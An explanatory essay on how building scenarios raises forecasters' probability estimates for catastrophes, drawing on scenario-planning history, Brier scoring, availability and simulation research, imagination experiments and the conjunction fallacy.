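# How building scenarios changes forecasters' confidence in catastrophe

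## Scenarios, probabilities and the problem of drifting confidence

Forecasters who study large risks, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic, often produce both scenarios, which describe a sequence of events leading to some future state, and forecasts, which state how probable an outcome is. Writing a detailed scenario about a disaster may lead a person to give that disaster a higher probability, and it is often unclear whether the higher figure is more accurate.

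A hypothetical forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance of happening within ten years. The forecaster then spends a week writing a detailed account of how it could happen, including who makes which decision, which safeguard fails and what follows. No relevant news arrives that week, but by the end of it the forecaster has raised the estimate to 12%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% probability, spends a week writing a scenario in which it happens, and then raises the estimate to 12%. The forecaster may have found a real route to disaster. If the original 5% consisted of 1% for this route and 4% for all others, a forecaster who learned that a safeguard they had counted on does not exist might raise this route to 8% and the total to 12%. The forecaster may instead have learned nothing, and the catastrophe may feel likelier because they spent a week picturing it, an effect psychologists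 have studied in experiments on imagination. The rise could also be noise, since the same person might have said 3% or 15% if asked on a different day.

Asking similar forecasters twice, a week apart and without writing scenarios in between, would show how much such estimates vary without it. Distinguishing discovery from imagination is harder, because both raise the estimate and the forecaster will probably describe either one as a discovery. Drift is a sustained movement in one direction, so a single revision like this one is not enough to count as drift. But if every new scenario adds a few points, the forecaster could have predicted the next rise, which conflicts with a rule of rational belief known as the martingale property.

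### Why planners left the probabilities out

Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s. The word came from the theatre, where it covered both the plot and the backstage instructions for putting on the play (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018, *Defining scenario*). The humorist Leo Rosten apparently suggested it to Kahn because he found "screenplay" undignified. Kahn's scenarios described different ways a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could come about. Millett (2009) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that they convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable.

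Kahn attached no probabilities to these paths. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) wrote that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He argued that writing out a crisis makes analysts deal with details they could skip in an abstract treatment, and gives them a feeling for the points at which a decision could change the course of events. He also warned against considering only probable scenarios, since many real sequences of events seem plausible only because they happened.

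Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business in the early 1970s. Millett notes that Kahn had written paths from the present to the future, while Wilson and Wack described alternative end states, regardless of the path. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack's team refused to assign probabilities, and Wilson later stopped using them too.

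Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at a major shift, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters had US output growing by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%. Shell's planners instead gave top management six scenarios for the oil market in September 1972, three of them built around a supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Yet in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the scenarios, and Wack concluded that a scenario had to change how managers pictured the world.

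Shell's planners developed the scenario to change minds, and that aim bears directly on the forecaster with the 12%. The planners didn't ask anyone for a probability before and after a scenario, so they couldn't check whether managers had come to believe too much or too little.

Later practitioners avoided assigning probabilities to scenarios for several reasons. According to Millett, they feared that a probability would make one scenario look like the prediction, so that plans for the others would lapse. They also thought numbers suggested a precision nobody had, and they found that teams could agree on what was plausible but rarely on how probable it was. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell's planners also had a logical objection. Probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and the planners did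 not believe anyone could draw up such a list for a distant future.

Scenario planners never avoided probabilities completely, though. Wack himself called the disruption stories the most likely outcome. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities, observed that teams and executives gravitate toward the scenarios they find most interesting anyway. Leaving out the probabilities hides that preference but doesn't remove it. Britain's National Grid, which publishes energy scenarios every year, declined to give probabilities and described each scenario as equally plausible. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Scenario Culture* that this comes close to a probability statement, because it endorses treating no scenario as more likely than another.

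There is some experimental support for what the planners hoped to achieve. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool built around either scenarios or forecasts. People with the scenario tool more often chose strategies that held up across the range of futures, largely, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst cases. That extra attention can help people choose a policy, but it may lead to errors when they state a probability.

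The distinction between scenarios and probability forecasts matters more now that many organisations want both. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) contrast forecasters, who work with probabilities, with planners who believe there are too many possible futures to judge anything except plausibility. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, is an attempt by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus to combine the two approaches. A project team would write scenarios, break them down into drivers and observable signals, turn the signals into questions with checkable answers, and feed the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise want US intelligence analysts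 to use forecasting alongside scenario planning. Under arrangements like these, people routinely estimate the probability of an outcome after spending a week on a scenario about it.

### Single stories, extremes and contrasting sets

The forecaster in the example wrote a single story leading to a disaster chosen beforehand. Cold War analysts often did the same. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) argued that the main deficiency of scenarios in defence research was that writers usually built them for a specific crisis or war designated by the user. When the ending is fixed, writers spend most of their effort explaining how events could lead to it and little on how they could stop short of it.

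Best-case and worst-case scenarios, sometimes with a neutral one in between, rank possible futures by how desirable they are. They give a range of outcomes but not the probability of outcomes near either end.

In a set of contrasting futures, the causes vary from story to story. Planners commonly use a two-by-two version, in which they pick the two most uncertain factors, give each a high and a low value, and write one story for every combination. Derbyshire and colleagues use the example of a mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries. Car sales could be 20 million or 100 million and the interest rate could be −2% or 15%, which makes four stories. Spaniol and Rowland drew on more than 400 earlier definitions of a scenario to write their own, which includes belonging to such a set. A disaster story on its own would not fully qualify under that definition, but forecasters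 of catastrophe tend to use the word more loosely.

None of these formats yields a probability by itself. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that a scenario specifying the price of electricity over time will almost certainly not come true exactly as written, and a handful of such scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. Adding a "something else" category completes the list, but someone still has to estimate the probability of that category.

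### Putting numbers on outcomes

A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes that an outcome will happen. A forecaster who gives an outcome a 5% probability should regard $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. If 4 of 200 similar dams failed within ten years, the base rate is 2%. Forecasters can start from this figure before considering any particular scenario.

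A conjunction of several events can never be more probable than any one of them. Shell's planners used this fact to discredit one of their own 1972 scenarios, which they called "three miracles". It required, among other things, that every oil province yield the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985. According to Wack, Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so and thought the chance that all of them would was very small. For three independent provinces, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

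A detailed disaster story is also a conjunction of events. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. The catastrophe can be more probable than the story because it can happen in other ways, so the forecaster's 12% has to cover the story and all the alternatives.

Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. If the forecaster raises the probability of catastrophe to 12% and leaves "no catastrophe" at 95%, the total is 107% and at least one figure is wrong. Calibration means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 12% probability, about 12 should occur. Coherent probabilities can still be poorly calibrated, because 12% and 88% add up to 100% however often such catastrophes happen.

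The Brier score, which goes back to work on weather forecasts in 1950, measures the error of a single forecast:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better, and evaluators average the scores over many questions. If the catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 12% scores 0.0144. If it does happen, they score 0.9025 and 0.7744. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, write the rule with a minus sign, so that higher is better. They class it as a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

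### Two meanings of confidence

In casual speech, saying you are highly confident that a team will win means you think a win is likely. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* warns against reading a US National Intelligence Estimate this way, because the estimate uses separate terms for how likely an event is and for how much the analysts trust their assessment. A 2007 directive required intelligence analysts to state their level of confidence, but according to the National Intelligence University it did not define the levels, and analysts and agencies disagreed about how confidence related to likelihood.

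Derbyshire and colleagues borrow an example to distinguish the two meanings. Miss Julie considers three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players thoroughly and expects a very close contest. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she has heard that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She may well give each player a 50% chance of winning in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

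Drift concerns confidence in the sense of probability, which here rose from 5% to 12%. Trust in the estimate is separate and could have risen or fallen during the same week, but it affects how far the probability should move. If Miss Julie learns which player is the professional, she should move from 50% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, while one more fact about the players she knows well should hardly change her estimate. A forecaster whose 5% rested on little evidence can therefore be right to jump to 12% after finding one good piece of evidence. But an estimate based on so little evidence is probably also the easiest for imagination or noise to shift.

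### Why catastrophe is a special case

Catastrophes are rare, so base rates give little guidance. No two states have exchanged nuclear strikes in the roughly eighty years since 1945. If the annual risk has been constant, eighty years without an exchange are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any annual risk up to about 3.7%, or 31% over a decade. Ten-year estimates of 5% and 12% both fall well within that range. Other catastrophes have no precedent. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom Derbyshire and colleagues quote, counted even the prospect of a European war among the matters for which no one could calculate a probability.

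Kahn saw scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. An analyst can learn from them how a war might start, but cannot work out how often wars happen by counting invented ones. Some scenarios are also written to help prevent the events they describe. *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988) presents scenarios of nuclear conflict in the early 21st century so that defence officials would be better prepared to avoid it. If officials act on such a scenario and no war follows, this does not show that the original probability estimate was too high.

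Scoring cannot settle the dispute between 5% and 12% either. If the true chance is 5%, the forecaster who says 12% does worse by an average of 0.07², or 0.0049 points per question, while chance variation in that gap on a single question is about six times as large. It would take around 150 independent questions of the same kind to distinguish the gap from luck at a threshold of two standard errors. Whether a global catastrophe will happen is only one question, and it stays open for ten years. Most members of expert panels who estimate such risks over a century will not live to see the answer.

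The only evidence left is indirect evidence about the forecaster. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe Roger Cooke's method, in which experts first judge past events whose outcomes they do not know, so that an evaluator can measure their calibration and correct for it. A good record on elections or oil prices is some evidence of skill, but it is hard to see how anyone would show that the skill carries over to unprecedented events.

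## How imagining an outcome raises its judged likelihood

Nobody can score a forecast of global catastrophe in time to learn from it, but psychologists can test how imagining an outcome affects forecasts of ordinary events. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to imagine different outcomes of the same event, such as one candidate or the other winning an election, and then ask everyone how likely each outcome is. On average, the groups start with the same information. If one group puts a candidate's chances at 60% and the other at 50%, at least one estimate is wrong by five points or more. The forecaster who went from 5% to 12% had no such comparison group.

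Koehler (1991) reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that people judge a possibility more likely once they have explained or imagined it. He also proposed an account of how this happens.

### Taking the outcome as true

A forecaster asked to explain how a war between two nuclear powers could start within ten years has to assume for the moment that it has started and look for causes. This is a sensible way to explain an event, but according to Koehler it causes trouble when the forecaster later judges how likely the war is, because the temporary assumption has already changed how they think about the problem.

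The forecaster now thinks mainly about war and much less about the other ways the decade could go. In looking for causes, the forecaster has found a border dispute, an impulsive leader and an ageing early-warning system, but none of the things that usually stop a crisis. The forecaster also reads the evidence differently. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe this step as judging how well the focal outcome, here war, fits the available evidence while assuming that outcome is true. The forecaster may never check how well peace fits the same evidence.

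That omission can move an estimate a long way. Suppose the forecaster starts at 5% and reads that the two states have moved troops to their border. Such movements, let us say, occur in 80% of the decades that end in war and in 60% of those that do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 6.6%

News of troop movements is weak evidence of war, because troops often move in peacetime. A forecaster who has spent a week assuming a war will notice that the movements fit the story and may not ask how often troops move when no war follows. If the forecaster guesses 20% for that frequency instead of 60%, the same news raises the estimated probability of war to 17%.

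An older explanation, which Hirt and Markman still called dominant in 1995, is that explaining an outcome leaves the arguments for it fresh in memory, so they come to mind first when the person has to judge its likelihood. Koehler's version adds that temporarily assuming the outcome is true changes which arguments people look for and how they interpret what they find. The two are hard to tell apart in experiments, since both predict that people will have more supporting material in mind when they give their estimate. They may have different implications for scenario writers, though. If temporarily accepting the outcome is enough, a dry contingency plan for a dam failure could raise its author's estimate as much as a vivid story would.

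### Availability and mental simulation

The older explanation comes from *Availability* (1973), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. Most of their experiments concerned things one can count, such as words beginning with a given letter. They suggested that for events that seem unique, people construct scenarios leading from the present to the event, and judge its likelihood by how plausible those scenarios are or how hard they are to produce. Someone judging whether a couple will divorce might try to imagine how it could happen. Divorce seems very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if one story is especially compelling.

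They also expected a compelling scenario to make others harder to think of, especially those that end differently. This would explain why people stop thinking of the alternatives in the last step of Koehler's account.

Availability can make people underestimate disasters as well as overestimate them. Tversky and Kahneman quoted a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, in which managers seemed to think they need not worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. The managers had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had seen. As an example of the opposite effect, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many readers must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one. They offered no data for this, and presented their discussion of scenarios as partly speculative.

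*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) describes building scenarios as a distinct process. A person runs a rough mental model of a situation and uses how easily it reaches an outcome to judge how readily the real situation would produce that outcome. One of the paper's examples is the likelihood that American forces would intervene within a decade to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields.

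Kahneman and Tversky compared imagining an outcome to Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs. If 120 of 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, its estimated probability is 12%. A forecaster who fixes the ending in advance steers every imagined run towards it, so the share of runs that end in catastrophe is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

The two psychologists had some evidence about which changes people make easily in a mental simulation, though it concerned the past. Students read a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a junction. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work earlier than usual. The students then completed the thought "If only...", as his family might have. When the route was unusual, 33 answers changed the route and 2 changed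 the departure time. When the departure time was unusual, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. The students tended to remove something exceptional from the story. They ignored arbitrary coincidences of timing, and nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier.

From observations like these, Kahneman and Tversky predicted that people who judge by simulation would favour outcomes with one plausible route over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, and dramatic turning points over gradual change. They called these predictions hypotheses and noted that research was lacking. If they are right, a forecaster will tend to overestimate the chance of a war that starts with a single bold decision, but may well underestimate the chance of a disaster that builds up gradually or needs a strange coincidence. The heuristic therefore gives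 no reason to expect people to overestimate the chance of catastrophes in general.

### The experiments on explaining and imagining

Lee Ross and colleagues published the first experiment on this effect in 1977. As Hirt and Markman describe it, participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then wrote an explanation of why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme. Although participants knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it thought the patient more likely to do it than others did.

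Ross and colleagues had asked for explanations, so people may have raised their estimates because they had worked out causes. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining was enough. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it.

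This suggests that searching for causes adds little, which fits both the availability heuristic and Koehler's claim that treating the outcome as true is enough. But the sample was small. If about half of the 97 students gave explanations, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two tasks would be roughly ±0.4 standard deviations, so explaining could have had a moderate effect of its own that the experiment didn't detect. Students who were only asked to imagine a Carter victory may also have thought of reasons for it. *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events* (Levi and Pryor, 1987) examined the same distinction between imagining outcomes and imagining reasons. A written scenario normally supplies both, so we can't tell from a forecaster's revision which of them caused it.

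The results of Carroll's second experiment were more mixed. Ninety-three undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches that close the season. However, the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's win-loss record. Perhaps the students predicted the record match by match, using what they knew of the opponents, but judged the chance of an invitation more from a general impression. If so, imagining an outcome would have less effect on estimates made by adding up separate parts, though one experiment on football is weak evidence for that.

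In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the work to events in people's own lives. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 paper, report that participants who imagined either winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that that event could happen to them. In a further experiment, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it than homeowners who had only received information about it. According to Gaesser (2013), in *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, the estimates that homeowners gave just after imagining predicted who would subscribe two to three months later.

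The election experiment is more relevant to catastrophe than the cable experiment, although the cable experiment is the most striking of the set. Homeowners decided for themselves whether to subscribe, so if imagining the service made them want it, they really had become more likely to buy it, and a higher estimate was correct. The same is true of giving blood or voting, which other researchers have studied. But a student who pictured a Carter victory did nothing to bring one about, and neither does a forecaster who pictures an earthquake. Forecasts of war may be an intermediate case if the people imagining it have some influence over policy.

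Experiments have repeatedly found the basic effect. Hirt and Markman list experiments on elections, sporting events, social theories and people's own performance on an anagram task, and in one of them participants still showed the effect a week after explaining a theory. Tešić and Hahn also say that studies consistently find that explanations increase confidence. However, most of this research was done before psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance, when journals seldom published experiments that found no effect. The effect may therefore be smaller and less consistent than the published results suggest.

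Research on memory suggests how large these effects can be. In experiments on "imagination inflation", people imagine a childhood event that did not happen to them, then rate how sure they are that it did, usually on a scale from 1 to 8. Brewin and Andrews (2016) reviewed this work in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* and found that imagining an event raised belief in it slightly, but that people still thought it unlikely to have happened. The comparison with forecasting is loose, because people can check a childhood event against their memories, but not a future one. Even a small shift can matter a great deal when the outcome is a catastrophe. If a forecaster's estimate more than doubles to 12%, the forecaster still thinks the disaster unlikely, but the expected loss has also more than doubled.

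Most participants in these experiments were students, though some were members of the public, such as the homeowners. They briefly imagined outcomes on topics the researchers had chosen, and few had any practice in giving probabilities. Experts who work with scenarios for days or weeks may respond differently, and a later section covers studies of such experts.

### When imagining is difficult

If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, then trying and failing to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this with a disease. People who found it easy to imagine having the disease thought afterwards that they were more likely to catch it. When the disease was hard to imagine, trying to imagine it made it seem less likely.

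This is difficult to explain if merely thinking about an outcome makes it seem more likely, since both groups thought about the disease. It fits the simulation heuristic well, because people who struggle to imagine how an outcome would happen take that difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely. Koehler's account can also explain it, because someone who assumes an outcome and then cannot find a plausible way for it to happen learns that it fits poorly with what they know.

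How easily people recall examples can affect their judgments more than what they recall. Psychologists asked people to recall examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour. Those who had to recall 12 unassertive examples later rated themselves as more assertive than those who had to recall 12 assertive ones. People apparently took the difficulty of finding a dozen examples as a sign that the behaviour was not typical of them. The difficulty stopped affecting their ratings when the experimenters gave them a reason to discount it.

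Scenarios might have a similar effect. A forecaster asked for two ways a pandemic could begin will probably think of them quickly and may raise the estimate. If asked for twelve, the forecaster may struggle after the fifth and conclude that pandemics do not begin so easily, despite having thought of more ways they could. But listing specific possibilities also tends to raise the total probability people give them, for reasons the next section explains, so the net effect of a long list is hard to predict.

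How likely a rare event seems may depend on how easily people can imagine even one example of it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with an incriminating DNA match. Jurors gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Suppose one person in a million has a given DNA profile. A juror can picture about three such people in a city of three million but probably nobody in a town of 5,000, even though the profile is equally rare in both places. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks about "a one-in-a-thousand chance per year" may have no example to picture until a scenario provides one.

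Some researchers want to make neglected futures easier to imagine. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, argue that banks and governments fail to act on modelled climate futures partly because the models give people nothing they can easily picture. They use the term "simulational fluency" for how easily someone can assemble an uncertain future into a connected sequence of events, and propose that a scenario's form affects it. Their paper presents a framework but does not test it. They acknowledge that a narrative can mislead judgement as well as sharpen it, and want organisations to assess the evidence for a future separately from how easily people can imagine it. The experiments above suggest that this will be difficult, because people tend to treat ease of imagining as evidence without noticing.

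### Imagining the same event again

A forecaster who spends a week writing a scenario goes through the same events many times. In earlier experiments, the more often people imagined doing something, such as giving blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it, but they were told to imagine a different instance each time. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested what happens when people repeatedly imagine exactly the same event.

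Thirty students at Boston University each listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. For each combination, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral encounter that could happen within five years. The next day they went through half of the 90 events three more times, with instructions not to add details. After a short break they imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each one was, from 1 to 5. Events they had imagined once that day and events they had imagined four times received these average ratings:

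| Type of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases for positive and negative events were statistically significant, but the increase for neutral events was not. The students received no new information between the ratings and had tried not to embellish, so this is about as close as an experiment has come to separating the effect of imagining an event from the effect of discovering something new about it. But they still rated the repeated events as more detailed. They may have added details despite the instructions, or the original details may have become clearer.

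Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that people would rate the likelihood of nearly all such specific events close to zero. A rise of half a point on their scale therefore can't be converted into percentage points. The role of emotion is also uncertain. Emotional events started out less plausible than neutral ones and were about level with them after four rounds, so repetition may have removed an initial doubt about emotional events without making them seem especially likely.

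Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease of imagining (0.42) and detail (0.38). With 30 people, these correlations are too imprecise to rank, and they don't show what caused the increase in plausibility. Still, they give some reason to doubt that ease of imagining alone explains the increase.

*Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015), a brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, partly replicated this result using nearly the same procedure with 22 participants. Average plausibility again rose with repetition, from 2.60 to 2.93. The earlier study had found the effect only for emotional events, but here plausibility also rose for neutral events, from 2.69 to 3.08, slightly more than for positive or negative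 ones. Writing in a neutral tone or choosing an unemotional subject therefore does not protect a forecaster from the effect.

Repetition seems to have a different effect when people imagine changes to the past. De Brigard and colleagues reported in 2013 that when people repeatedly imagined a different outcome for an event in their own lives, that outcome came to seem less plausible to them. One possible reason is that each repetition also reminds people of what really happened, whereas nothing has yet happened to contradict an imagined future. Analysts who repeatedly imagine a historical near miss ending in catastrophe, such as a nuclear false alarm leading to war, might then grow less worried about it, while those who repeatedly imagine a future war grow more worried. That contrast needs to be tested on such events before anyone relies on it.

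### Memories as material for new risks

People can only imagine a new risk using what they already remember. Economists have built this idea into a formal model of belief, in which someone who thinks about an outcome recalls experiences that resemble it, whether or not they concern the same subject, and uses them to simulate the outcome. In simplified form,

judged probability = F / (F + A)

where F is the recalled material that helps the person picture the outcome and A is the material that helps them picture the alternatives. Each memory contributes the chance that it comes to mind multiplied by the chance that it yields a believable simulation.

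When someone judges the chance of dying from a new virus, hospital stays might make up 20% of what comes to mind as they think about dying of it. Half of those memories yield a believable picture of death and nothing else does, so F is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. If A is 0.90, because most of what they recall makes survival easy to picture, the judged probability is 10%. If a relative then spends a week in hospital with a broken hip, hospital stays might rise to 40% of what comes to mind. F doubles to 0.20 and, with A unchanged, the judged probability rises to 0.20/1.10, or 18%, although the person has learned nothing about the virus.

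Memories can also lower an estimate by crowding out other memories. If the same person is preoccupied with a lawsuit, and hospital stays shrink to 10% of what comes to mind, F drops to 0.05 and the judged probability to about 5%. This makes Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that one scenario can block another more precise. It also implies that a forecaster who has just finished a detailed scenario will recall it whenever the question comes up again, because the invented episode resembles the question more closely than any real experience does.

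In the survey of COVID-19 beliefs that the economists used, respondents on average overestimated how deadly an infection was, but their estimates varied widely. People who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were also more pessimistic about COVID. The economists took this as a sign that beliefs depend partly on how easily people imagine rare things. But some people may give high percentages whenever the true figure is small, which would produce the same pattern without any imagining.

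Respondents were more pessimistic if they or a family member had recently gone through a serious health problem. This result is harder to explain in that way. People in poor health have good reason to expect a worse outcome for themselves, but these respondents were also more pessimistic about others, whose risk had not changed.

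## How added detail and added branches distort probabilities

Writing a scenario changes how a forecaster describes an outcome as well as how easily they imagine it. The writer may add detail to one path, such as a cause or a motive, which can never make the description more probable. The writer may also add branches, which are separate ways the same outcome could happen. Listing more branches doesn't change the outcome's probability, though it may remind the forecaster of one they had overlooked. In experiments, people often raise their estimates after either kind of addition.

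### A cause that makes the outcome seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested how professional forecasters respond to added detail. They surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that, in that same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations. Everyone chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

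The second group gave higher estimates, although every future with both an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension. The psychologists found the same pattern when they asked the forecasters about oil consumption and 245 students about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America.

| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
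| US-Soviet suspension of relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The conjunction fallacy is judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

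Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a suspension of diplomatic relations a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The probability of both is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind first, and the forecaster may not lower it enough.

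Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Most students (58%) chose the second. When the researchers gave the age to an unrelated Mr G. instead, so it could no longer help explain the heart attack, only 29% made the error.

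Adding a motive to a scenario can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students who ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a smuggler put "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" above "killed one of his employees", even though the second also covers revenge and self-defence. From this and similar problems, the psychologists concluded that a motive raises the estimate when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. They suggested that the effect was smaller in the oil scenario because anyone who imagines a large drop in consumption thinks of higher prices anyway.

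This makes the Istanbul result harder to interpret. If the most effective causes are ones people had not thought of, the forecasters may have learned something from the added cause. Those who gave 0.14% may have overlooked Poland, in which case their figure was too low and the other group's may have been about right. The Polish government had declared martial law seven months earlier, so nearly all of them must have known of the crisis, but they may not have connected it with the question. The experiment shows that at least one of the two averages is wrong, but not which one. Tversky and Kahneman treated the fallacy as a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate outcomes that are easy to imagine and underestimate the others. They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how common such errors are.

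The details that scenario writers add make a story more convincing but less probable. This is a problem for any long scenario, including AI 2027, an account of AI development that a later section covers.

### Whether people misunderstood the question

Many critics have argued that people who commit the conjunction fallacy are answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Someone who sees "suspension" beside "invasion and suspension" might reasonably take the first to mean a suspension without an invasion. That interpretation can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the statements, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes.

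People might also take "probable" to mean something like "worth saying", a possibility Tversky and Kahneman discussed. In ordinary conversation, people prefer statements that balance accuracy against information. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one that it will be between 3% and 12%, although the second is more likely to be right. But Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explains numerical estimates, and it does not apply to bets. They offered students a bet on a series of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could bet that the sequence red-green-red-red-red would come up, or the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can never come up without the shorter one, yet 62% of those who considered the bet hypothetically chose the longer one, apparently because its mix of colours looked more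 typical of the die.

A third possibility is that people read "A and B" as "B, if A happens". The psychologists tested this with a version of the health survey that asked for percentages. Students asked what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack gave an average estimate of 59%. Students who had committed the fallacy estimated that 45% of all men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The gap suggests that most of them had not answered the conditional question, although some may have.

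The wording of a question can still make a large difference. When students estimated percentages in the health survey, 65% gave the conjunction a higher figure than heart attacks alone. When the researchers described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, only 25% made this error. Asking students first to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55 reduced that share to 11%. Such results became important to critics of research on biases, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), who argued that these errors largely disappear when people think in frequencies, and that the rules of probability do not apply to beliefs about a single event.

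The second part of that argument is hard to accept when money is involved, and it would exempt nearly every forecast of catastrophe from the rules. A person who held both Istanbul averages would pay 47 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both an invasion and a suspension occur, and would sell for 14 cents a ticket that pays $100 if a suspension occurs. That person would lose at least 33 cents whatever happened, even though the forecasts concern a single year, 1983.

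The first part has better support, but the students helped by the frequency format had answered both questions and could see that one group of men contained the other. A forecaster working on a single scenario sees only the detailed version. Tversky and Kahneman argued that even a sophisticated judge would find it very hard to ensure that an event never seems less probable than a narrower version of it.

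### Support theory and the listing of branches

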